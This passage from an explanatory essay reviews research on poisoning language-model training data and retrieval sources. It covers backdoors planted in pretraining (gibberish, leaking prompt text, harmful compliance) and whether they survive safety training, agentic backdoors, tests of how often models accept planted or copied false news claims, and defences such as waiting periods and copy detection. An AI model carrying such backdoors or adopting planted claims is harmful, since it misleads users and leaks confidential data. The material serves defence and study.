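These results come from training an already pretrained model on a few thousand examples, so they don't show that planted web pages work best when spread through a crawl. An attacker who posts pages for pretraining usually can't control their order anyway, because the developer shuffles them.

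### What later training removes

If training on clean data gradually removes the effects of poisoned data, the fine-tuning every chatbot goes through might remove the effects of data planted in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested this in 2024 with four kinds of planted behavior, using poisoned data for each that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

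| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the confidential text of its prompt | Yes | Persisted, and more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favoring a product or a false comparison | No | Persisted |

The case in the last row is the closest to a planted falsehood. One model kept giving the false answer that California is larger than Texas, no matter who asked. But planted preferences mostly disappeared in Graf and colleagues' larger models, so how well a planted belief survives probably depends on details such as the wording and the later training.

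The pattern in the table makes sense if later training mostly corrects the behavior it covers. Safety training is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it trains against the one behavior that disappeared. It contains little about the area of Texas and nothing about ferries. The researchers also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behavior properly. Similarly, Souly and colleagues almost completely removed the backdoor from their language-switching Pythia models by fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers, but they knew exactly which behavior they were trying to undo.

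More recent work gives less reason to rely on later training to remove poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poison from pretraining can survive several stages of clean later training, more often in larger models.

How later facts are taught also affects whether a model keeps an earlier one. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact, then ten others, and checked whether it could still use the first. The model retained the first fact 37.6 percentage points more often when they taught the later facts through varied examples instead of one repeated statement. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. A developer who adds corrections as repeated statements may therefore damage the model's knowledge of true facts that the corrections don't cover.

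### Does a model become more sensitive as training goes on?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a more general kind of damage: how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupted. They trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a share *ε* of corrupted text, and found that the damage Δ roughly followed

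Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>

Doubling the corrupted share doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 if *a* is 1.5. No single figure describes how sensitive a model is to bad data, because both *C* and *a* changed during training and were higher in larger models at comparable points.

Their explanation is that a model learns some patterns quickly and others very slowly, and that a little corrupted data can greatly change how the model learns the slow ones because clean data constrains them only weakly. As training continues, less clean signal remains to be learned, while the influence of the corruption keeps growing. They proved their main results for a much simpler model than a language model, and the link between the two depends on assumptions they have not yet confirmed.

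In these runs, corrupted data was mixed in throughout training, so the results concern how long a model trains, not whether it learns a falsehood early or late. They also measure overall quality, which could stay the same even if a model repeated a false ferry time with complete confidence.

### Does a model know what it learned last?

A model that could tell which of its beliefs were recent might treat them with more caution. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked inside the language model Llama 3.2 1B for information about how recently it had learned a fact. They took facts about 16,000 historical figures and replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another.

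They used linear probes to look for traces of the order. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "early" or "late" depending on whether the total is above a threshold. The researchers set the weights using 80% of the people in two groups and tested the probe on the other 20%, so it couldn't succeed just by memorizing who was in which group.

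The probe distinguished people in the first group from those in the last more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was less accurate on neighboring groups, especially early ones. Training the model on an old group again moved that group to the "recent" end. After 30 more training passes through all six groups shuffled together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore took a model trained on two groups in sequence and fine-tuned it to answer which group a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for names left out of that fine-tuning. The model can thus use the information when trained to, but the researchers don't claim that it does so in ordinary answers.

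In principle, a developer could train a model to lower its confidence in whatever it learned most recently. Several of the findings suggest that this would work poorly against planted content:

- **The trace is mostly about subjects, not individual facts.** When every person appeared in both of two stages and only the type of question differed, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time. After mixed training, that trace vanished. A false departure time for a ferry line the model has long known about is a new fact on an old subject, so it would be hard to pick out.
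- **Shuffling from the start leaves no trace.** When the researchers mixed all six groups from the beginning, the probes did no better than chance. In a shuffled pretraining run, the order wouldn't reveal a page's age even if the model remembered it perfectly.
- **More training also looks more recent.** Giving one group 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further toward the "recent" end. An old fact with a sudden burst of copies might look new.

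Even a perfect trace would mark both the correct new time of 19:30 and any hoax about the ferry as recent, so a developer who acted on it would lose much of the benefit of the update.

### How much old data does an update need?

A developer who updates a model usually has the opposite worry, that the new data will overwrite too much. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes older training data into the update.

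In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay a model needs. They divided Common Crawl web text into 114 sets by the month each crawl was released, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first set, then updated it for each later set in turn. In each update, a share *α* of the text came from the newest month, and the rest came in equal parts from all the earlier months.

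For three choices of *α*, the table shows how much worse each updated 3-billion-parameter model predicted text than a model trained from scratch on all the months together. A negative number means the updated model did better.

| Share of new text in each update | Web text from earlier months | Web text from the current month | Current PyTorch manual | Current mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
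| All | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Half | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| Equal shares for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.119 | −0.025 |

Models updated without replaying older text stayed current but forgot earlier material. Giving every month an equal share of the training text preserved earlier material but left the models less current, because by the last update the newest month supplied less than 1% of the text. An even split between new and older text was the best compromise on general web text. Combined with a learning rate that fell from one update to the next, this split nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computing.

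The right amount of replay also depends on the subject. Replaying old answers about mathematics helps because they remain correct, but replaying old text about PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly, does harm. A fixed share for all subjects will therefore be wrong for some of them. *Replay on Demand* (2026) proposes letting old and new examples compete for places in the update, so that replay increases when the model starts to forget. This did at least as well as fixed shares across several subjects and models.

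New crawls also supply some replay by accident, because many of their pages are old. Öncel and colleagues added no old data on purpose, yet five of their six models became better at questions about events from before their cutoffs. But averages hide many changes in both directions. After its update, OLMo2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about newer events, and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes are due to luck, since each question has only two possible answers, but a developer who looks only at the net gain of 12 points won't notice which answers went from right to wrong.

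Replay protects whatever was in the old data, including planted content. If a false ferry time came in with the March crawl, each later update that replays March trains the model on it again and works against any correction. The developer has to delete the page from the stored data as well as add the right time. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), text generated by the model can replace stored pretraining data in replay. The developer then doesn't need to keep the old pages, but if the model has already learned the false time, its own text may repeat it, and there is no original page to delete.

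## What does waiting before trusting new content gain, and what does it cost?

A developer can also hold a new page back for a few days to see whether anyone objects. Programmers, network administrators and Wikipedia's editors already use set waiting periods, during which they hold new content back or give it less weight. Their records show how much waiting can help and how attackers get around it.

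### How soon do people catch a malicious release?

Most software uses packages, which are code that other people publish in registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many projects install new releases automatically, so an attacker who takes over a package author's account can reach thousands of projects before anyone examines the code. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours before npm removed them.

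In November 2025 William Woodruff, who writes about software security, argued that projects should wait before installing anything new. Of the ten attacks he examined, eight had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Dreizler (2026), in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages*, gives a later list with the same proportion:

| How long the attack lasted | Attacks |
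|---|---|
| 4 hours or less | TanStack, LiteLLM, chalk and debug, axios, Nx |
| About 1 day | tj-actions, Shai-Hulud |
| About 3 days | Sha1-Hulud 2.0 |
| About 5 weeks | xz-utils |
| About 4 months | polyfill.io |

Waiting one week would have avoided the first eight attacks, and waiting one month would have avoided no more.

Both lists cover only attacks that somebody found, mostly on popular packages. A malicious package with few users can go undetected for much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on PyPI that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

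### What have software tools adopted?

npm added an optional waiting period in February 2026, and Bundler, which installs packages for the Ruby language, followed in June. By September so had many other tools, according to *package manager trends* (2026). They disagree about the length. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates to its extensions by two hours, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends at least three hours, as Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* reports. pnpm, another JavaScript tool, now waits one day unless the user changes the setting, as its lead maintainer Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, explains. Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

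Seven days was the most common choice before that default existed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects, and 64% of their general delays were exactly seven days. Few of these projects may have worked out that figure themselves. Warnings from security-checking programs prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such program, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than seven days by default.

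### How much does a wait remove?

Suppose 1,000 new claims appear, of which 900 are true and 100 are planted and false. Every two days, people find and remove half of the remaining false claims, and they never remove a true one. After two days, 50 of the 950 claims left are false, or 5.3%. After seven days, about 9 of 909 are false, or 1.0%.

Some falsehoods may be so obscure or so well made that nobody ever catches them. The last column assumes that a fifth are never caught.

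| Days waited | Planted share if all can be caught | Planted share if a fifth never are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

In the last column the share never falls below 2.2%, because 20 false claims remain among 920 however long the system waits.

### How long should a system wait?

Waiting also has a cost, because the system goes without true claims in the meantime. Let *p* be the planted share at the start, *h* the half-life of planted claims (the time in which people remove half of them), *L* the loss from accepting one, and *c* the average cost of delaying a claim by a day. If the system waits *t* days, its expected cost per claim is

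*cost* = *L* × *p* × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> + *c* × *t*

The first part is the loss from planted claims that outlast the wait, and the second is the cost of the delay. After *t* days, waiting slightly longer reduces the first part at a rate of *L* × *p* × (ln 2 / *h*) × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> per day and increases the second at a rate of *c*. The system should stop waiting when these are equal, which gives

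*t* = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L* × *p* × ln 2 / (*h* × *c*))

Suppose 10% of claims are planted, half of the remaining planted claims are exposed every 2 days, trusting a planted claim causes a loss of 100, and each day of waiting causes a loss of 1. The best wait is then 3.6 days, which lowers the expected loss per claim from 10 to 6.5. Waiting a week gives an expected loss of 7.9, and waiting two weeks gives 14.1, which is worse than not waiting at all. If each day of waiting causes a loss of more than about 3.5, the formula gives a negative wait and the system should act at once.

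The result depends on the half-life in a less obvious way:

| Half-life of planted claims | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 13 hours |
| 1 day | 2.8 days |
| 2 days | 3.6 days |
| 5 days | 2.4 days |
| 7 days or more | None |

A short wait removes nearly all falsehoods if people catch them within hours, but if people are slow, each day of waiting removes too few to justify the delay. The best wait is also shorter when some falsehoods will never be caught. If these make up a fifth of all falsehoods, it falls from 3.6 days to 2.9.

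The formula assumes that people remove planted claims at a steady rate, which Dreizler's list contradicts. Half of the ten attacks on it ended within four hours, but two lasted for weeks or months. The next table applies the same loss and planted share to these ten attacks, and assumes that waiting avoids any attack that ends before the wait is over.

| Wait | Attacks not avoided | Expected cost if delay costs 1 a day | Expected cost if delay costs 0.1 a day |
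|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Just over 1 day | 3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Just over 3 days | 2 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 7 days | 2 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Just over 5 weeks | 1 | 36 | 4.5 |

The best of these waits is about one day if delay does a lot of harm and three days if it does little. Ten attacks are too few to show whether three days is better than seven, but they give little support for Snyk's 21 days.

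Delaying most software updates probably does little harm. In Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026), Dreizler describes introducing a one-week wait at his company and argues that developers seldom need a release less than a week old. He exempted the company's own packages because they were unlikely to contain malware and a week's delay would have frustrated colleagues.

The loss from waiting isn't steady for other information either. A report that tonight's last ferry leaves at 19:30 is useless to a chatbot that waits a day before trusting it, but a chatbot that waits a week to trust a change to next summer's timetable loses almost nothing.

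### When should a system skip the wait?

Some updates fix a security hole that attackers already know about, and waiting to install them leaves the hole open. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) compared ways of updating against the campaigns that government-linked and similarly persistent hacking groups ran from 2008 to 2020. Updating immediately gave the lowest probability of a break-in, although about one campaign in four could still succeed.

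Tools therefore make exceptions. Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Hex, a package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait when the package version a project already uses has been withdrawn or has a published security warning.

Hex's rule would suit a chatbot too. If the ferry company has marked its old timetable as expired, the chatbot gains nothing by repeating the old time of 21:00 while it waits for confirmation of 19:30. The rule would be fairly hard to abuse, since the notice has to come from the company. If the chatbot instead skipped the wait for any page labeled urgent, attackers could label their own pages that way.

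### Is anyone checking?

Waiting helps only if someone or something checks the claim in the meantime. A week's wait catches malicious releases because people and programs look for them. It would catch very few honest mistakes, since *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that ordinary security flaws took a median of about 71 months to reach a public database after the first flawed release.

English Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) found that editors there flagged about 90% of hoax articles within an hour of the first review, while about 1% survived for more than a year. The removal rate must fall over time, because if 90% of the remaining hoaxes disappeared every hour, none would be left after a day. A hoax that gets past its first reviewer is much more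 likely to survive than a new one, partly because fewer people look at it again.

npm and Wikipedia remove content they find to be false or malicious, so anything still there after a week is somewhat more credible. Waiting is less useful for pages on an author's own site, where nobody else removes a hoax. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page could stay up for years, and that would not be evidence that the contest took place. When the wait ends, a search system has to look for corrections elsewhere, and in a data void there may be none.

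### What happens if everyone waits?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people don't wait. Those who install a release immediately act as unpaid testers, and everyone else learns from the harm those testers suffer.

Suppose early users make four-fifths of the discoveries, automatic scanners make the rest, and nine in ten of those users wait. Discovery slows to 28% of its former rate, and a half-life of 2 days becomes about 7. Waiting is then no longer worthwhile for anyone, according to the formula above.

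The objection is weaker if many malicious releases can be discovered before they harm anyone. Scanners can examine a release before anyone installs it. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with only two false alarms a day. Package authors can also notice a release they didn't make.

The essay proposes that the registry itself hold every release for a few days, during which it would notify the package's authors, run scanners, show the public what had changed and let volunteers test the release. This would protect people who never configured a wait. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, with new packages waiting 2 to 10 days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing".

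A search engine could hold new pages in the same way, but no scanner can tell from a page's text when the last ferry leaves. Someone has to ask the company or go to the dock. If every chatbot ignored the page for a week, fewer people would read it, and passengers who might have complained about a wrong time would never see it. The error would do less harm that week, but it might still be unchallenged when the week ended.

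### Blocks on new domains

Network administrators face a similar choice about new domain names, which criminals buy for fraudulent sites. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) found that security companies had blocklisted 10% of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under endings such as .com and .shop. Interisle estimates that criminals may have bought 20%, including domains that the blocklists miss or haven't yet caught. A block on all new domains would therefore delay between four and nine other domains for every criminal one.

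The anti-spam organization Spamhaus lists new domains for only 24 hours, which affects few honest sites because legitimate owners rarely use a domain that soon. *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, recommends blocking new domains for 32 days. That would catch more attacks, but it would also block honest sites that have already opened, perhaps including the ferry blogger's.

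Even 32 days is often too short. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined about 1.16 million domains that attackers appeared to have registered themselves. Security tools first detected 30% of them within a week of registration, but the median age at detection was 60 days, so a 32-day block would have ended before most were detected. The true median may be higher, because the researchers assumed that any domain at least three years old was an honest owner's site that had been hacked. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, found a median age at detection of 16 days.

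These ages include any time the domain spent unused. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites a finding that the average phishing campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A criminal can therefore leave a domain idle for two months, then finish an attack in a day.

### Attackers who wait longer

Some criminals leave domains unused for months because filters distrust young ones, according to Interisle. Of the domains registered in 2024, 2.3 million first entered blocklists between June and December 2025, at least five months after registration. The attackers who broke into customers of the software company SolarWinds registered one of their domains in 2018 and barely used it for two years.

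A sudden surge in traffic to an old, quiet domain may be a better warning sign than recent registration. In 2021, Unit 42 looked for domains that had been quiet for months or years and then had a surge of traffic within a day. It classed 3.8% of them as malicious, compared with 1.3% of newly registered domains.

The best-documented case of a patient attack on software is xz-utils, a small compression library used on many Linux systems. Someone using an invented identity spent two to three years contributing useful work to the project, according to *patch fast let it bake*, a post on the personal blog greg.heffner.live. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes a long campaign to pressure the maintainer into handing over access. Once the contributor could publish releases, they hid a backdoor in the library's test files that would have let them into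 other people's computers.

A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The malicious releases had been available for about five weeks. A seven-day wait would have ended about four weeks before the discovery. A six-week wait would have protected its users, but if the engineer had also waited six weeks, there would have been no slow login to investigate. The waiting period depended only on the release's age, so it did not account for the years the attacker had spent building trust in the person who published it.

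An attacker can sometimes avoid the wait by releasing content that already carries an old date. For one type of package, Dependabot counts the wait from a date recorded when the author prepared the code, not from its release, so a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately. The wait should start when the registry first receives the package or, for a web page, when the crawler first receives the text.

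The waiting period should also restart when the text changes. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, which stops an attacker from adding malicious code to a version people already trust. Websites have no such rule, so someone could publish a correct ferry timetable in March and change one departure time in June. A search system that counted only the page's age would treat the false time as three months old.

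## How strongly should a model discount new information?

The right discount depends on how often the fact changes, how long ago the model's knowledge ended, and how likely the report would be to appear if nothing had changed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines these factors. The model starts with the odds that the fact has changed, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the report is if the change is real than if it isn't.

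### A page about a new mayor

Suppose a port town gets a new mayor every eight years on average. A chatbot whose knowledge ended 300 days ago finds a page on an unfamiliar site that names a new one. (The figures in this example are invented.) If a change is equally likely at any time, then

*chance of a change* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

where *t* is the time since the knowledge cutoff and *T* is the average time between changes. For 300 days and eight years, this gives 9.8%.

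Of 1,000 such towns, about 98 have a new mayor and 902 don't. If pages report 95% of real changes, 93 of the 98 have a page reporting a new mayor. If a page this weak would also appear for 5% of the towns without a change, because of a mistake, a joke or a hoax, 45 of the 902 have one too. So 93 of the 138 towns with such a page, or 67%, really have a new mayor.

Other assumptions give very different results for the same claim:

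| Situation | Chance of a change before reading | Chance of the report if nothing changed | Chance of a change after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak page, 300 days after the cutoff | 9.8% | 5% | 67% |
| The same page, but the model thinks one day has passed | 0.03% | 5% | 0.6% |
| One page, and somebody has a strong motive to plant the claim | 9.8% | 50% | 17% |
| Several independent outlets | 9.8% | 0.01% | Over 99.9% |

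The second row shows how a model can reason correctly and still deny a true event. If it assumes that its training has just ended, it will dismiss a page that has a two-in-three chance of being right.

The page in the third row could have the same wording as the page in the first, but perhaps the town has just held a bitter election and the losing side wants people to think it won. The 0.01% in the last row is the chance that two outlets both report a false change if each does so 1% of the time and neither relies on the other.

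The formula also shows how a model should lose confidence in its memory when it has read nothing new. Its confidence that the old mayor is still in office should be about 90% after 300 days and 78% after two years. The model can restore that confidence by searching and finding no report of a change. If pages report 95% of real changes, and a false report appears 5% of the time, finding no report after 300 days lowers the chance that the mayor has changed from 9.8% to 0.6%.

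The hardest number to estimate is how often a false report would appear. If that rate is 1% instead of 5%, the first row's result rises from 67% to 91%. If it is 20%, the result falls to 34%. The rate also depends on how the system behaves. If people learn that one weak page is enough to change a chatbot's answer about mayors, more of them will write such pages, and those pages will deserve less trust.

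### Why doesn't one recency prior fit all claims?

Suppose the same weak page reported a different kind of change, again 300 days after the cutoff:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Chance of a change before reading | After one weak page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted opening year of the ferry line | 1,000 years | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| Mayor | 8 years | 9.8% | 67% |
| Ferry timetable | 6 months | 81% | 99% |

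Before the model reads anything, the odds of a change are about 5,000 times higher for the timetable than for the opening year. A single multiplier for all new claims would be badly wrong for at least one of the two.

A 99% chance that the timetable has changed does not make the page's new time 99% likely to be right. If a chatbot readily drops old departure times for a route that changes often, it will also drop them when someone invents a new time. For such facts, the chatbot should treat the time it remembers as unreliable and look for the company's own timetable.

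A system could learn these rates from past changes. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) estimates a "shelf life" for each kind of fact from how often people record it and how much its value changes between records. A genetic mutation may appear once in a patient's file and remain true for life, while a blood pressure reading may be out of date within hours. In tests on 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, using one rate of decay for every kind of fact did 18 times worse than ignoring time.

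Karhade also found that, for nearly every group of facts, the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced soon. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, because treatments end. Mayors are probably another exception, because they are most likely to be replaced around elections. A system that knows the election calendar should use it instead of the eight-year average.

Karhade's method treats a new record with the same value as confirmation of the old one, and measures the value's age from the new record. That makes sense for blood pressure, because somebody has measured it again. On the web, a new copy of last year's timetable would cause an outdated time to be treated as recent.

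### Five policies

Few systems calculate these odds. Developers and researchers have proposed simpler policies, and the table shows how a system following each one would treat a report of a new mayor.

| Policy | One page, real change | One page, hoax | Ten copies of a hoax | Independent reports of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank newer pages higher | Favors it | Favors it | Favors them | Favors them |
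| Let the model's memory win | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects them | Rejects them |
| Let the retrieved text win | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| Require independent sources to agree | Holds it back | Holds it back | Holds them back, if it detects the copying | Accepts them |
| Report uncertain claims as unconfirmed | Mentions it with a caveat | Mentions it with a caveat | Mentions them with a caveat, if it counts them once | Accepts them |

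Any policy treats an honest page that no other source supports the same way as a hoax that looks identical, because the evidence is the same. Policies differ in whether they lead the model to believe the hoax or doubt the honest page, and in whether further evidence can change its conclusion.

### Ranking newer pages higher

The usual way to favor new pages is a time-decay weight, which shrinks as a document ages. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula:

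*score* = *α* × *similarity* + (1 − *α*) × 0.5<sup>*age*/*h*</sup>

The weight *α* sets how much similarity in meaning counts compared with age. The half-life *h* is the time it takes the recency part of the score to halve. With Grofsky's default settings (*α* = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days), a document gets 0.3 for recency on its first day, 0.15 after two weeks and 0.075 after four. After a few months it gets almost nothing, so the formula barely distinguishes a page that old from one written in 1995.

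The best case for decay is a question about the current state of something that changes often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for the memory of AI agents, on the grounds that people's preferences change and that the newer of two conflicting records is usually the current one. Grofsky tested whether the newest relevant item reached the top ten results:

| Collection | Queries | Successes by similarity alone | Successes with default settings | Successes with the best settings tried |
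|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented security logs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 849,579 login records | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4,500 descriptions of software flaws | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Ten queries is a very small sample, and the invented logs were so alike that ranking them by date was enough. In the test on software flaws, the setting that found the most new items also lowered the share of relevant results in the top ten from 84% to 68%. None of these tests measured whether the newest item was true, and a planted page with today's date would get the full recency bonus.

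Decay fails when the question isn't about the present. Suppose a user asks when a ferry line opened. With the default settings, a ten-year-old local history with a similarity of 0.85 scores about 0.60. A week-old page with a similarity of only 0.60 scores 0.63, so it ranks above the history.

*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 897 questions about news stories. Without time weighting, the model's accuracy was 45.0%. Favoring recent passages lowered it to 38.1%, while favoring passages close to the date the question was about raised it to 48.8%. But that gain depended on giving the system the correct date. When a program had to work out the date from the question's wording, accuracy was 45.9%, barely better than without time weighting.

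Syed and colleagues also argue that the rate of decay should depend on how quickly the underlying quantity changes. In hospital records from 100 patients, the best rate was zero for diagnoses and highest for laboratory results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise advises fast decay for customer service and slow decay for law and medicine. That advice is reasonable on average, but it would keep an overturned medical guideline ranked near the top. A notice of when the guideline stopped being valid would fix that better than any decay rate.

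Some systems nevertheless come with one half-life for everything. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which uses 30 days. The effect of age also depends on how a system combines it with similarity. Grofsky adds the two scores, so an old but very relevant document can still rank well. Multiplying them penalizes old documents more heavily. With a 30-day half-life, a document from 300 days ago keeps about a thousandth of its score.

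A system also has to measure the age of information from the right date. One baseline in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) sorts documents by when the system took them in, so an old timetable fetched this morning counts as new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes memories whose age resets whenever the agent uses them, so a planted memory that the agent keeps consulting would always count as recent.

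### When memory and the retrieved text disagree

A developer can instead tell the model which source to favor when its memory and a retrieved text disagree. Under Bayes' rule, always favoring memory treats the chance that the fact has changed as zero, and always favoring the text treats the chance that the report is false as zero. Both assumptions are wrong as general rules, but each is nearly right for some questions.

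A model should favor its memory on settled matters it knows well, such as who won an election ten years ago. Lai and Huang propose this policy after their FutureBench tests, in which a prompt that warned of misleading passages and favored memory recovered 83–99% of the correct answers lost under a checking prompt. A milder version, which asked models to weigh the passage against their knowledge, did less for recent events. It lowered o4-mini's adoption of planted answers from 82% to 69% but changed the other four models' rates by at most 1.3 points. When the answer has changed since training, a model that favors its memory will wrongly reject the new answer.

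A model should prioritize retrieved text when the developer controls what it can retrieve. For example, a hospital that keeps a database of its current guidelines wants the model to follow them, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models nearly always follow an up-to-date document. Some tests also encourage this habit, such as FaithEval, which Lai and Huang describe. Part of it rewards a model for following the text it is given even when that text contradicts known facts. But if a model has this habit on the open web, anyone who can get a page into the search results can choose its answer.

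A better rule would base the weight a model gives its memory on the kind of fact. The model would rely heavily on memory for the year a ferry line opened and hardly at all for tonight's departure time.

### Why copies don't count as confirmation

Journalists and researchers have long preferred to wait until independent sources agree. The last row of the mayor example shows why, since agreement between separate outlets settles the question there. But the calculation works only if each outlet got its information independently.

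Suppose three pages name the new mayor. If the mayor hasn't changed, and each page would still appear 5% of the time independently of the others, all three would appear only 0.0125% of the time. A real change would produce three such pages fairly often, so the chance that the mayor has changed rises to 99.9%. But suppose two of the pages automatically copy the first. They would appear whether the first page is true or false, so they add no evidence, and the chance stays at 67%, the same as with one page.

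Copying is common even when nobody wants to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The true figure is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Among 150 matched pairs sampled, the most common causes were news agency stories and newspapers with the same owner.

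The researchers then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one or more invented news reports. This is the share that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
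| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

Two of these models are small and all four are at least a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems, but the pattern is still useful. The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. When the three copies came from one outlet instead of three, Llama accepted none of the claims, so it was responding to the number of outlets named at the top of the reports.

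Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. Three copies of one report should count as one report, which it had accepted 64% of the time. Instead it accepted none of the copied reports, and it also rejected true claims that carried the same note. It accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, and a language model can reword a report in seconds.

### How can a system find out who copied whom?

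*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a database research paper, explains that shared errors are the best clue that sources are not independent. A trip has one correct departure time and many possible wrong ones, so two careful sites will agree on 19:30 without any contact. If they give the same wrong fare and misspell the captain's name in the same way, one has probably copied the other or both have used the same source.

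*Data Fusion* (2015) calculates this with Bayes' rule. It estimates the probability that two sources share an origin, discounts the copies, works out which values are probably true, and repeats the process with the improved estimates. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from an accurate source is hard to detect because it leaves no shared errors. The method is also weaker for breaking news because it needs many overlapping facts, and two new sites that have published one story each offer very few.

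Comparing the text itself works for crude copies. Metales and colleagues' detector, which looks for shared runs of five words, caught 92% of the reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

They therefore tried a different test, which measures the share of names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report that are missing from the earlier one. Independent reporters usually add something, such as another witness. They counted a report as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. This fell to about 70% of rewrites when phi4 added invented details. The test also caught only 17% of human-written articles that drew on the same source, because journalists add their own details to agency stories.

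After a system groups copies of a report, it still has to decide whether to accept the claim. Metales and colleagues simulated a model that learns from a stream of reports, in which half of the true claims had only one source. Accepting a claim after three reports let in every lie that its author had copied ten times, but only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two separate groups of copies let in 57% of those lies and half of the truths. The detector misses 8% of copies, so it has a 57% chance of missing at least one out of ten, and each missed copy looks like a second source. An attacker can beat such a rule by sending more copies.

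Showing a model one report from each group and letting it judge worked better. With lies inserted among 15,084 real news articles, this cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from over half to 9%, and reduced its acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. This approach doesn't stop two sites that agree on a lie and write it up separately. It also helps little if the model accepts a single report anyway, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did.

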